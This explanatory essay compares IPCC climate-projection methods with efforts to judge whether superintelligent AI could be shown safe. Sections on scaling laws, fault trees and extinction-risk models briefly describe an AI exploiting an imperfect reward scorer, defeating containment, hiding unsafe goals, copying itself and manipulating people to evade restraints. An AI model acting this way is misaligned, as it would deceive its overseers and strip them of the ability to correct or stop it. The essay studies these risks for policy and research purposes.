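# IPCC climate projections compared with predictions about superintelligent AI

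## The judgement to be made and the terms it needs

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that day. Superintelligence here means AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The signatories call for a prohibition on developing it until most scientists agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead.

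Nobody has built a superintelligent system, so scientists who reached that consensus would be judging something they had never observed. Climate scientists have faced a similar problem for decades. Nobody has observed the climate of 2100, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) regularly reports how far the planet would warm under different emissions paths. Climate scientists produce these projections through steps that outsiders can inspect and dispute. It is unclear how many of those steps AI researchers can take, and whether the result would amount to a finding of safety.

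The Future of Life Institute publishes two different signature counts for the statement. The statement's site gives 71,390, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō, while the institute's list of open letters gives 134,015. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in AI, along with Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, reports a US poll in which 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the present lack of regulation. A poll can measure public agreement, but it can't establish what scientists would be agreeing to if they called superintelligence safe and controllable.

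### Making the safety condition testable

Critics attacked that vagueness at once, as the AI commentator Zvi recounts in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objected that he could not see how research would proceed under an "until proven safe" rule. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". His reply is a fair defence of a campaign, but a weaker one for a scientific panel, whose members could all endorse "safely" while meaning different things by it.

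Absolute safety is not a candidate meaning. Zvi, who signed, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe and wants the risk brought down to an acceptable level. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and opposes a halt, agrees on this much: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the right choices can make the risks very small but never zero. So the condition has to become a claim about probability, something like this:

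> If developers build a system of kind K and run it under safeguards S, the probability that it causes harm H within period T is below p.

In symbols, the judgement is that P(H within T | K, S) < p, where the bar means "given". The same form covers "controllably" if H includes people losing the ability to correct the system or switch it off. H, T, K, S and p all have to be specified, and the evidence that scientists would need depends on how each one is.

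The first term to settle is the kind of system. The signatories wrote "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin wrote "most", and the difference affects which systems count. A system that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and most office work but negotiated poorly might count under "most" and not under "essentially all". With the looser wording, researchers could study existing systems that fall only a little short of the line, whereas the stricter wording would require them to extrapolate further. They must extrapolate under either wording, because the prohibition covers development and the verdict therefore has to come before the system exists.

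An inspector also needs something to measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute of how states could carry out such a prohibition. It proposes measuring the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, forbidding training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitoring those above 10²². Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody knows at what scale dangerous abilities appear; they estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, already took about 4 × 10²⁴. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, favour perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Both quantities are easier to measure than "outperforms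 all humans", but scientists would also have to establish how the measured number relates to what a system can do.

Harms differ even more in the evidence needed to assess them. The context that the Future of Life Institute supplied for its statement lists harms ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction. Economists can watch for job losses in employment data. Testers can measure how much a model helps someone who wants to make a weapon, and how often its safeguards fail. Neither method works for the harm that most worries Scher and colleagues, an AI system that permanently disempowers humanity, because the trial that revealed the danger would itself be the disaster. Evidence about that harm has to come from how developers trained the system, what researchers can learn about its internal workings, and how weaker systems behave. Scher and colleagues consider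 those internal workings effectively opaque at present.

Someone then has to choose p. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers in which 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task. They call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and point out that the nuclear industry, among others, guards strictly against risks hundreds of times less likely. A lower p requires more testing. Suppose testers could run independent trials that each faithfully reproduced real use, and saw no failures. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, they would need n trials such that (1 − p)ⁿ is no more than 0.05, so n is roughly 3/p. For p = 10% that is 29 trials. For 0.1%, a hundredth of that risk, it is about 3,000, and for one in a million about three million. At the strictest thresholds, relying on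 trials alone becomes impractical, and scientists would need to understand why the system behaves as it does.

The probability of catastrophe depends on the period it covers. A steady 0.1% chance each year adds up to about 9.5% over a century, so an annual figure that looks strict can fail the test that Scher and colleagues apply. A trial run can also provide evidence for a claim about a short period. Over decades, the claim has to cover altered copies, new uses and any successors the system helps to design, none of which a trial run includes.

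Safeguards (S) may be the most important blank to fill. Amodei argues that the risk from AI is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll, but depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, "the probability that superintelligence causes a catastrophe" has no value until someone specifies S. Evidence that a safeguard exists on paper is also not enough to show that it operates, which requires inspecting the people as well as the machine. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman do not say where the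 first limit should sit, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach, so K and S remain unspecified a year after the statement.

### The IPCC and CMIP

The IPCC is a United Nations body with 195 member governments. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988. It does not run climate models or do research. Every several years it recruits scientists, whom it does not pay, to read and weigh the published literature and report what researchers know and with what confidence. For the 2021 volume on the physical climate, 234 authors drew on more than 14,000 publications. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts, and government delegates then approve the summary line by line with the authors in the room.

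A climate model is a computer simulation of the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice. It is based mostly on physical laws, with approximations for processes too small to simulate, such as the formation of individual clouds. The models belong to research centres such as the UK's Met Office, the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg and the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton. If each centre chose its own experiments, nobody could tell whether two results differed because of the models or the experiments. The World Climate Research Programme therefore started the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) in 1995. Dozens of centres run the same experiments, such as quadrupling carbon dioxide or simulating the years since 1850, and publish the output in a common format. Other researchers analyse the output and write papers, which the IPCC assesses.

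The IPCC reports what would follow from each emissions path, and governments decide how much warming they will tolerate. No panel of climate scientists is asked to declare a path safe. The signatories of the superintelligence statement would give scientists the larger task of declaring superintelligence safe, unless someone else sets the value of p.

### Projection, prediction and the other terms

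Heating a house can illustrate the terms. Suppose a house loses 200 watts for every degree by which the inside is warmer than the outside. That rule is a very small model. If the rooms are kept at 20°C while the outdoor air averages 0°C, the heating must supply 4 kilowatts, or about 3,000 kilowatt-hours over the 31 days of January.

The outdoor temperature and the thermostat setting are drivers, which the model takes as given. The heat that the house uses is the response, meaning what the modelled system does when the drivers change. A scenario is a plausible and internally consistent description of how the future could develop, written to supply the drivers. An example is a cold January with a grandparent staying and the thermostat at 20°C day and night. A description that included both a freezing January and a summer breeze in the same month would not be a scenario, because its parts contradict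 each other.

"If January averages 0°C and the thermostat stays at 20°C, the house will use about 3,000 kilowatt-hours" is a projection. It states what would follow if the conditions held and makes no claim that they will. "The house will use about 3,000 kilowatt-hours in January" is a prediction, because it also includes a claim about the weather and the family's habits. If January turns out mild, averaging 5°C, the house will use about 2,200. The prediction has then failed, while the projection may have been perfectly good. (To find out, the family would feed the actual weather into the rule and compare the answer with the meter.)

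Validation is testing whether a model is good enough for a stated purpose. The family could compare the rule's results for the last five winters with their old bills. If the two agree within 5%, the rule is good enough for planning a monthly budget. This would not show that the rule is true, since the rule leaves out wind and sunshine, or that it is good enough for other purposes. For a night of −25°C, colder than any in the bills, the rule gives 9 kilowatts, even if the boiler could not deliver half of that.

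For climate, the drivers include emissions and the response includes warming. For AI, a driver might be the computing power used in training, and a response might be a change in what systems can do or how they behave. The template for the safety condition is also a projection: given K and S, the chance of H is below p. But the signatories wrote that superintelligence *will be done* safely, which is a prediction and includes the claim that developers will keep to the safeguards. Scientists who study AI systems might one day provide evidence for the conditional part. The rest concerns companies, governments and enforcement, and needs a different kind of evidence.

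### Where AI stands in late 2026

Nobody has yet built superintelligence in the statement's sense, though AI systems now complete long tasks with little help and do part of the work of AI research. Zvi, in *AI #195*, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra among the new models of November 2026. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, had proved the 167-year-old Riemann Hypothesis. Elon Musk credited the proof to "super intelligence", but proving a theorem with a human mathematician falls far short of doing essentially all cognitive tasks. At the end of November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future AI,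 a delay that would make sense only if the models contributed to that work. Wang, who heads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, thinks superintelligence is very close. Zvi thinks superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, and adds that they might not.

Two international bodies now assess the science of AI for governments: the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN panel's 40 members serve three-year terms independently of governments and companies, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The panel launched its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, and its next annual report is due to inform a UN meeting in May 2027. Its co-chair Maria Ressa said that the panel had required broad scientific consensus before including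 a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), and she summed up one conclusion as "control is not guaranteed". This finding is the closest thing so far to the consensus that the signatories asked for, but it supports the opposite conclusion.

Reaching a defensible verdict, in either direction, takes several steps in a fixed order. Researchers build a model that links causes to outcomes, then write the scenarios that supply its drivers, as climate researchers have recently done for the seventh round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP7). They test the model against existing observations, then under conditions unlike those they used to build it. They combine the evidence that passes these tests and state how confident they are. Next, they check whether earlier calculations that declared something untried to be safe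 were right, which gives some idea of how far to trust the result. Finally, they reach a verdict. For this last step, AI developers have begun to borrow the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use and setting.

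## Building a model that links causes to outcomes

Climate scientists calculate warming from emissions in three steps. They work out how much of the emitted carbon dioxide stays in the air, how much extra heat the planet retains as a result, and how much the surface must warm before the planet loses heat as fast as it gains it. Each step has an equation, though physics supports some of the equations much better than others. A model for AI would have to link the computing power used in training to what happens to people, and equations exist for only some of the steps in between.

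### From emissions to warming

Carbon doesn't disappear, so the first step is partly to account for where it goes. Between 1850 and 2019 people emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (GtCO2), according to the IPCC. It takes about 7.8 GtCO2 to raise the concentration in the air by one part per million, so if all of it had stayed in the air, the concentration would have risen by about 306 parts per million. It rose by only about 125, because plants, soils and the ocean took up the rest. Conservation of mass fixes the total, but the split among air, land and ocean depends on how fast forests grow and how much gas seawater absorbs, and both of those change as the planet warms.

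Earlier rounds of CMIP gave every modelling group the same carbon dioxide concentrations, so the range of projected warming did not reflect uncertainty about the carbon cycle. In the seventh round, models that simulate the carbon cycle start from emissions and calculate the concentrations themselves. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, calls this a significant improvement because the range will now include that uncertainty.

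Carbon dioxide absorbs some of the infrared radiation by which the Earth loses heat. When its concentration rises, sunlight arrives as before but less heat escapes. Climate scientists call the resulting imbalance a radiative forcing and measure it in watts per square metre. For a doubling of carbon dioxide, Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, in *The Earth’s Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, put it at 3.93, give or take 0.47. Each further doubling adds roughly the same amount again, so

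F ≈ 3.93 × log₂(C/C₀)

where C is the concentration and C₀ the starting value. Between 1750 and 2019 the concentration went from about 278 to about 410 parts per million, for which the formula gives 2.2. Forster and colleagues arrive at 2.16 for the same period. Methane and other greenhouse gases add to this. Aerosols, the fine particles that come largely from burning fuel, work the other way by reflecting sunlight and brightening clouds. They took back about 1.1, with a range from 0.4 to 1.7. All human influences together came to 2.72.

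A warmer surface radiates more heat, so the imbalance shrinks as the temperature rises. The IPCC draws this as a line that starts at the forcing and falls to zero as the surface warms. If each degree of warming sends an extra λ watts per square metre to space, the balance returns at a warming of

ΔT = F/λ

Climate sensitivity is the value of ΔT for doubled carbon dioxide. If nothing changed except the temperature, λ would be about 3.2 and a doubling would cause about 1.2°C of warming. But warming also adds water vapour, a greenhouse gas, to the air, melts reflective snow and ice, and alters clouds. Adding up these feedbacks, Forster and colleagues get a λ of 1.16, which gives 3.93/1.16, or 3.4°C. After weighing other evidence, including past climates, their best estimate is 3°C, and they consider it very likely that the value is between 2°C and 5°C.

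Clouds are the largest source of uncertainty. Forster and colleagues estimate that changes in clouds reduce λ by 0.42, but the very likely range runs from a reduction of 0.94 to an increase of 0.10. If everything else stayed at its central value, a reduction of 0.94 would leave λ at 0.64 and the sensitivity at about 6°C, while an increase of 0.10 would give a sensitivity of about 2.3°C. Other evidence counts against a value as high as 6°C, though it doesn't exclude values above 5°C. Because the sensitivity is calculated by dividing by λ, a modest error about clouds produces a large error about warming when λ is small.

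These are final temperatures, which the planet approaches slowly because the ocean takes a long time to heat up. If carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year, the surface would have warmed by only about 1.8°C by the time the concentration doubled.

### Laws, approximations and emulators

A full climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into boxes, often about 100 kilometres wide, and moves heat, air, water and salt between them in short time steps. Whatever leaves one box must enter another. The equations of motion and the conservation of energy and mass were not fitted to temperature records, and there is no reason to expect them to stop holding in a warmer climate.

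The model has to approximate anything smaller than its grid boxes. A thunderstorm, for example, may be only a few kilometres across, so the model cannot simulate its rising air directly. Modellers instead write a rule that estimates how much air rises and how much rain falls from the average temperature and humidity of the box. They write similar rules for cloud cover, and set some of the constants by comparing the output with observations. These rules can shift the results considerably. The sixth round of CMIP models had a higher average climate sensitivity than the fifth. Forster and colleagues trace the increase in some of these models to changes in how they represent clouds outside the tropics, which modellers had made to match satellite observations better. Some of the high-sensitivity models then fitted recent warming and past climates less well, so representing clouds more realistically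 had not made them more reliable overall.

Because energy is conserved, scientists can also estimate how much heat the Earth has gained in two ways and compare the results. Forster and colleagues calculate from the forcing and the planet's response that the Earth should have gained about 340 zettajoules between 1971 and 2018 (a zettajoule is 10²¹ joules). Measurements, mostly of ocean temperature, give 284, with a range from 96 to 471. The agreement is loose, but the two figures come from different data and could have been inconsistent.

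Full models are slow, often simulating only a few years per day of computing. For many purposes researchers use an emulator, a very small model that reproduces the global average temperature of the large ones. Smith, Cummins and colleagues (2024), in *fair-calibrate v1.4.1*, describe how they calibrate one called FaIR. It treats the planet as three layers, with the surface at the top and the deep ocean at the bottom. Leaving out the terms for random year-to-year variation, its equations for temperature are

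C₁ dT₁/dt = F − κ₁T₁ − κ₂(T₁ − T₂)

C₂ dT₂/dt = κ₂(T₁ − T₂) − εκ₃(T₂ − T₃)

C₃ dT₃/dt = κ₃(T₂ − T₃)

Each T is the warming of a layer and each C its capacity to hold heat. The forcing F heats the top layer, which loses κ₁ watts per square metre to space for each degree it has warmed and passes some heat downward at a rate set by κ₂. The middle layer passes heat to the bottom one in the same way. The factor ε adjusts for a side effect of deep-ocean heat uptake. Once every layer has warmed equally, no heat flows between them and the first equation reduces to T₁ = F/κ₁, which is the earlier formula for climate sensitivity with κ₁ in place of λ.

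Smith and colleagues first fitted these equations to 49 full models, using an experiment in which each model runs for 150 years after an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide. They could describe each model with eleven numbers. They then drew many possible combinations of these numbers and kept the small fraction that agreed with observed temperatures, ocean heat and the assessed climate sensitivity. An emulator can simulate tens to thousands of years per second, and the IPCC relied on that speed to assess more than 1,800 scenarios in its 2022 volume on cutting emissions.

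FaIR is fast, but it gives only a global average and does not simulate storms or coastlines. Its projections also depend on the emissions history that users supply. When Smith and colleagues calibrated it twice against similar observations, using a different record of past emissions each time, it produced two very different projections for the same future scenario.

### A projection worked by hand

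The IPCC finds that warming rises almost linearly with the total carbon dioxide ever emitted, by about 0.45°C for every 1,000 GtCO2, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. A reader can use this relationship to estimate warming directly from total emissions, without modeling the steps between them, and so check one of the new projections.

The seventh-round High scenario, which Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, built to show the highest plausible emissions if governments rolled back their climate policies, has about 3,820 GtCO2 between 2024 and 2100. Human activity had already warmed the planet by 1.37°C in 2025, according to Forster (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*. So:

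3,820 × 0.45/1,000 = 1.72°C of further warming

1.37 + 1.72 = 3.09°C in 2100

This sum counts emissions from 2024 and 2025 twice. At roughly 40 GtCO2 a year, they account for about 0.04°C, so correcting for this lowers the answer to 3.05°C. Hausfather ran the same scenario through 841 versions of FaIR and got a median of 3.3°C, with a range from 2.6°C to 4.4°C. The hand calculation is about a quarter of a degree below that median. The gap is similar for the Medium scenario, in which governments keep their 2025 policies and emissions total 2,814 GtCO2. The hand calculation gives about 2.6°C for that scenario, compared with 2.9°C from FaIR.

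Most of the gap probably comes from substances other than carbon dioxide. The 0.45°C covers carbon dioxide alone, while FaIR also includes methane, nitrous oxide, aerosols and the rest. The 1.37°C includes the effect of these other substances so far, so the hand calculation in effect assumes that it stays constant until 2100. Carbon dioxide supplied 2.16 of the 2.72 watts per square metre in 2019, or 79%. If the effect of the other substances instead grew in step with carbon dioxide, the further warming would be 1.72°C divided by 0.79, or about 2.2°C, for a total of about 3.5°C. FaIR's 3.3°C lies between the results of the two assumptions. This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, because Hausfather does not divide the 3.3°C among the substances. A small part of the gap comes from an updated record of volcanic eruptions, which changes the nineteenth-century baseline and adds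 0.03°C to 0.05°C to all his figures.

The shortcut has limits too. The IPCC supports using the straight line only over a stated range of total emissions, and finds little evidence for using it once people remove more carbon dioxide than they emit. Within those limits, anyone who doubts the 3.3°C figure can recompute most of it on paper and dispute the rest.

### Computing power and prediction error

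For AI, the corresponding chain would run from computing power to prediction error, then to capability, to behaviour and finally to what happens to people. The link from computing power to prediction error does have an equation.

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. Its loss is a measure of how badly it predicts. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results, which researchers call a scaling law:

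L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that would remain however large the model grew, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

DeepMind's Gopher model had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.99. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes a similar amount of computing, it gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. A model a quarter of the size should therefore do better if it is trained on more tokens. DeepMind built that model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, the measure that Altman and Brockman proposed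 for limits on AI. The perplexity is 7.3 for Gopher and 6.9 for Chinchilla, roughly as if each model were choosing among seven equally likely tokens each time.

Two years later Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data points from one of the original paper's charts and found that the published constants fitted them poorly. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The original and corrected curves nearly agree where there is data but diverge beyond it. For Chinchilla itself, the correction only moves the predicted loss from 1.94 to 1.97. For a model with a hundred times the parameters and a hundred times the text, the original constants give 1.75 and the corrected ones 1.85.

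There is a decent case that these regularities are more than curve-fitting. Similar power laws appear in models of language, images and other data across many orders of magnitude, so they are unlikely to be accidents of individual experiments. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, before training finished, from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020), Sharma and Kaplan offer a theoretical explanation. They argue that a network learns by dividing its data into ever smaller regions, so if the data vary in d independent ways, the error should fall with N at an exponent of about 4/d. This matched the exponents they measured in small networks trained on artificial data whose dimension they controlled.

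A scaling law still has weaker support than a law of physics. Scientists can measure in a laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, without using temperature records, and then use the result to calculate warming. The constants in the Chinchilla formula, by contrast, were fitted to the same curve the formula is meant to extend. Nobody has derived them for human language from anything more basic, so nobody can say in advance which changes in conditions would alter them. Conditions have also changed, because developers now train models extensively by trial and error on tasks as well as by predicting text, and the formula has no term for that.

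### Capability and its economic effects

We could forecast a model's loss perfectly and still not know what the model could do. Loss is an average over every token in the text, and an important skill may affect very few of them. OpenAI reported that part of GPT-4's ability to write short programs was predictable from smaller models. But on a test of judging whether a bet had been wise regardless of its outcome, earlier models had become worse as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed that trend.

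Researchers have therefore looked for regularities in capability itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives them tasks, mostly in software, that it has also timed skilled people doing. For each system it fits a curve of success against the time a person needs, and reads off the length of task at which the system succeeds half the time. In its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), this time horizon is 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR then fits a line through the logarithms of such figures, which amounts to

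H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/τ)

where H₀ is the horizon at the starting date and τ is the time it takes to double.

The value of τ depends on where the line starts. METR gets about 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. To go from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, which is ten months at the fastest of these rates and 22 months at the slowest. In March 2026 METR also corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. A larger problem is that systems have outgrown the tasks. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. This is common in the field. A 2026 review from the research organisation RAND, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting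 and Scenario Analysis*, finds that leading tests often become too easy within two years. (Language models drafted most of the text, and researchers directed and checked it.)

The METR trend has a more basic limitation as a model of causes, because its only input is the date, which doesn't itself make AI systems more capable. Computing power, training data and funding all grew over these years and methods improved, but the trend doesn't separate their effects. It can support a prediction that assumes this growth will continue as before. Scher and colleagues propose that governments cap training runs, and the trend can't produce a projection for that scenario because it has no input that represents the cap.

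GATE, from the research institute Epoch AI, does have drivers. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues present it in *GATE* (2025) as an integrated assessment model, the type climate researchers use to link the economy to emissions. Investment buys chips and pays for research, which together raise the effective computing power available to AI. This lets AI take over a larger share of the tasks in the economy. Automation raises output, part of which goes back into chips and research. A user can change how much computing it takes to automate everything, or how hard investment is to speed up, and see how growth and wages change. However, the user sets the link between computing power and automated tasks by assumption, because no economy has gone through the process.

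The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, models a similar loop inside AI companies. In its model, the speed of software improvement depends on programmers, computing power for experiments, and researchers' judgement about which experiments to run. Progress speeds up as AI takes over the coding and later the judgement, and the model covers this process up to superintelligence. The forecasters estimate when AI could replace a company's programmers from METR's trend and their own estimate of the time horizon such a system would need. The resulting date is therefore subject to both METR's uncertainty about τ and the forecasters' uncertainty about the required time horizon.

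GATE and the AI Futures model are real attempts to link causes to outcomes, and they may be the best models available for planning a budget or a timetable. Their outputs are growth, wages and dates. Automated workers in GATE do the tasks their owners give them, and the equations cannot represent workers that act against their owners. The AI Futures model can give a date for superintelligence but no probability that people would be able to switch it off. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to test models driven by computing power as thoroughly as others examine climate models. That would make the models' dates more trustworthy, but it would not add the missing link between AI's capabilities and whether people can control it.

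### From capability to behaviour and harm

Capability alone doesn't determine behaviour. A developer can train one copy of a model to refuse requests for help with weapons and another to comply, and the two may have nearly the same loss and time horizon. Predicting behaviour therefore requires further drivers, such as the goals that training rewarded and the safeguards around the system.

Researchers have fitted an equation to AI behaviour in one narrow case. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) measured this effect in language models. The researchers trained a model to get high scores from an imperfect automatic scorer and tracked how a better scorer rated the same answers. Under reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, the better scorer's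 ratings followed a curve of the form d(a − b log d), where d measures how far the model had moved from its starting point. The ratings rise at first, then fall as the model learns to exploit the imperfect scorer's mistakes. The researchers could fit this curve only because they had a better scorer to compare with. That scorer was itself a model standing in for human opinion, and the experiment could produce nothing worse than a poor answer.

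For large-scale harm there are diagrams of what would have to go wrong. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, use a fault tree, a method that engineers also apply to nuclear power stations. They consider an AI that improves itself until it can overpower humanity. In their tree, catastrophe requires six conditions together:

- superintelligence by this route is possible
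- somebody builds the initial system
- containment fails
- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail
- the AI does not make its own goals safe
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones

The diagram also shows where interventions such as review boards and confinement would act, so it can include the safeguards that anyone giving a safety verdict must specify.

Barrett and Baum's model has no numbers, because they judged many of the quantities too uncertain to estimate without much more research. The probability of catastrophe depends heavily on those numbers. If the six conditions were independent and each had a probability of 50%, catastrophe would have a probability of 1.6%. At 90% each, it would be 53%. The conditions are also unlikely to be independent, since an AI clever enough to defeat containment might also be better at hiding unsafe goals from the people trying to correct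 them. Climate scientists can launch a satellite to reduce their uncertainty about clouds, but it is much less clear what instrument would narrow the probability that containment fails against a system more capable than its designers.

### What a model of extinction risk would have to contain

A fault tree lists the events that would have to combine, but it does not simulate how an AI system would bring them about. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines what a model would need before it could be informative about that process. Its test case is the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction, and it takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true. The argument for the hypothesis is roughly that people cannot specify their values perfectly, that an agent with an imperfect goal has reason to take apart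 its surroundings for resources, and that humans depend on those surroundings. On this argument, a powerful enough agent would also get around any restrictions by manipulating people, copying itself, breaking the mechanism that restrains it or doing something nobody foresaw.

A model can help assess an argument without being accurate, but it must be able to represent what the argument is about. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of a debate over whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model with a stationary Moon cannot settle that debate, however precise it is otherwise. The researchers similarly derive a condition for models from each step of the extinction argument. They add a general condition, NC0, about the modeller's intentions, and a separate one, FS, about whether experts could solve the model.

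| Condition | What a model needs | An example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| NC0 | Its designers built or chose it mainly to be a reasonably accurate picture of the thing they are studying | Chess as a model of medieval war |
| NC1 | "Human", "happy" and "harm" are not basic building blocks | A game with two buttons, "help" and "harm" |
| NC2 | The agent can alter or dismantle almost anything | A virtual conference venue full of inert objects |
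| NC3 | Some outcome stands for human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the boat can crash |
| NC4 | At least one way round restrictions exists: other agents that react flexibly, self-copying, restraints that are part of the environment, or dynamics unknown to the designer | A model of Earth built inside the game Minecraft |
| FS | Outstanding experts could find near-optimal strategies for each goal and prove that they are near-optimal | The real world |

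FS is hard to satisfy together with NC1 to NC4. Mathematicians can solve some versions of poker because the cards cannot be melted down, the players cannot clone themselves and no player can change the rules. A model that meets NC1 to NC4 cannot rely on those simplifications. None of the examples that Kovarik and colleagues devised to satisfy some of the conditions also satisfies FS. They conclude that a rigorous theoretical evaluation of the risk might be exceedingly difficult. Testing it by experiment instead might require building ever more powerful AI. If the risk exists, present scientific methods could therefore be unable to detect it.

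That conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because Kovarik and colleagues do not prove that every model meeting the conditions is intractable, and the conditions are necessary rather than sufficient. The hypothesis also concerns unlimited optimisation, which may never be achievable. FS is also a stricter standard than climate models meet. Nobody can solve the equations of the atmosphere exactly, so modellers simulate them and compare the results with observations. Similarly, Kovarik and colleagues allow that a model that fails only FS could still serve as a testbed for experiments.

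The other conditions are harder to set aside, and they matter even more to someone hoping to find that a system is safe. If a simulation gives an agent no means of copying itself, the agent will never escape that way in any number of runs, but only because the simulation left that route out. To support a safety verdict, a modeller would have to show that the simulation included every route to harm that mattered, even those its designers had not thought of.

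Kovarik and colleagues suggest that researchers might split the risk into independent problems, each with a model small enough to manage. Climate scientists already specialise in this way, in areas such as sea ice, clouds and soil. Conservation laws help them combine their models, because the heat that the air loses to the ocean must equal the heat that the ocean gains from the air. Researchers with separate models of containment, persuasion and an AI's goals would have no equivalent rule for checking that the models were consistent with each other.

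## Writing the set of scenarios

Researchers worked out the High scenario's 3,820 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide without a climate model. They imagined a world of trade barriers and abandoned climate policies, then calculated how much fuel it would burn. Physics is little help in judging whether such a world is likely, so climate scientists write scenarios separately from calculating warming. AI researchers have also written scenarios, some in great detail, but these often mix people's choices with what AI systems do as a result.

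### From a storyline to a climate model run

A climate scenario begins as a storyline, a short account of how societies develop. The High scenario uses Shared Socioeconomic Pathway 3 (SSP3), or "regional rivalry". In Van Vuuren and colleagues' version, nationalism revives, governments turn to security and domestic problems, and climate policy collapses because few countries still care about it. Researchers then attach numbers to the storyline, such as each region's population and income.

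A modelling team feeds those numbers into an integrated assessment model, along with assumptions about technology costs and government policy. The model calculates how much coal, oil, gas and solar power people would use and how they would use land. *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a scholarly book about the IPCC, counts about 30 of these models in the IPCC's fifth assessment report. The models combine parts of economics, engineering and environmental science, and have no common theory. For CMIP7, the organisers asked modelling teams for several versions of each scenario and chose one version of each, the "marker", to pass on to climate modellers. The seven markers come from seven different models. Some of the difference between the High and Medium scenarios may therefore come from the models rather than the policies those scenarios represent.

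The result is an emissions path, which gives yearly figures for carbon dioxide, methane, aerosol-forming pollutants and other emissions, along with maps of land use. The researchers adjust the path to match recorded emissions for 2023. In spring 2026, climate centres began running these paths through their own models to at least 2150. Each run takes so much computing that the organisers had to keep the set small.

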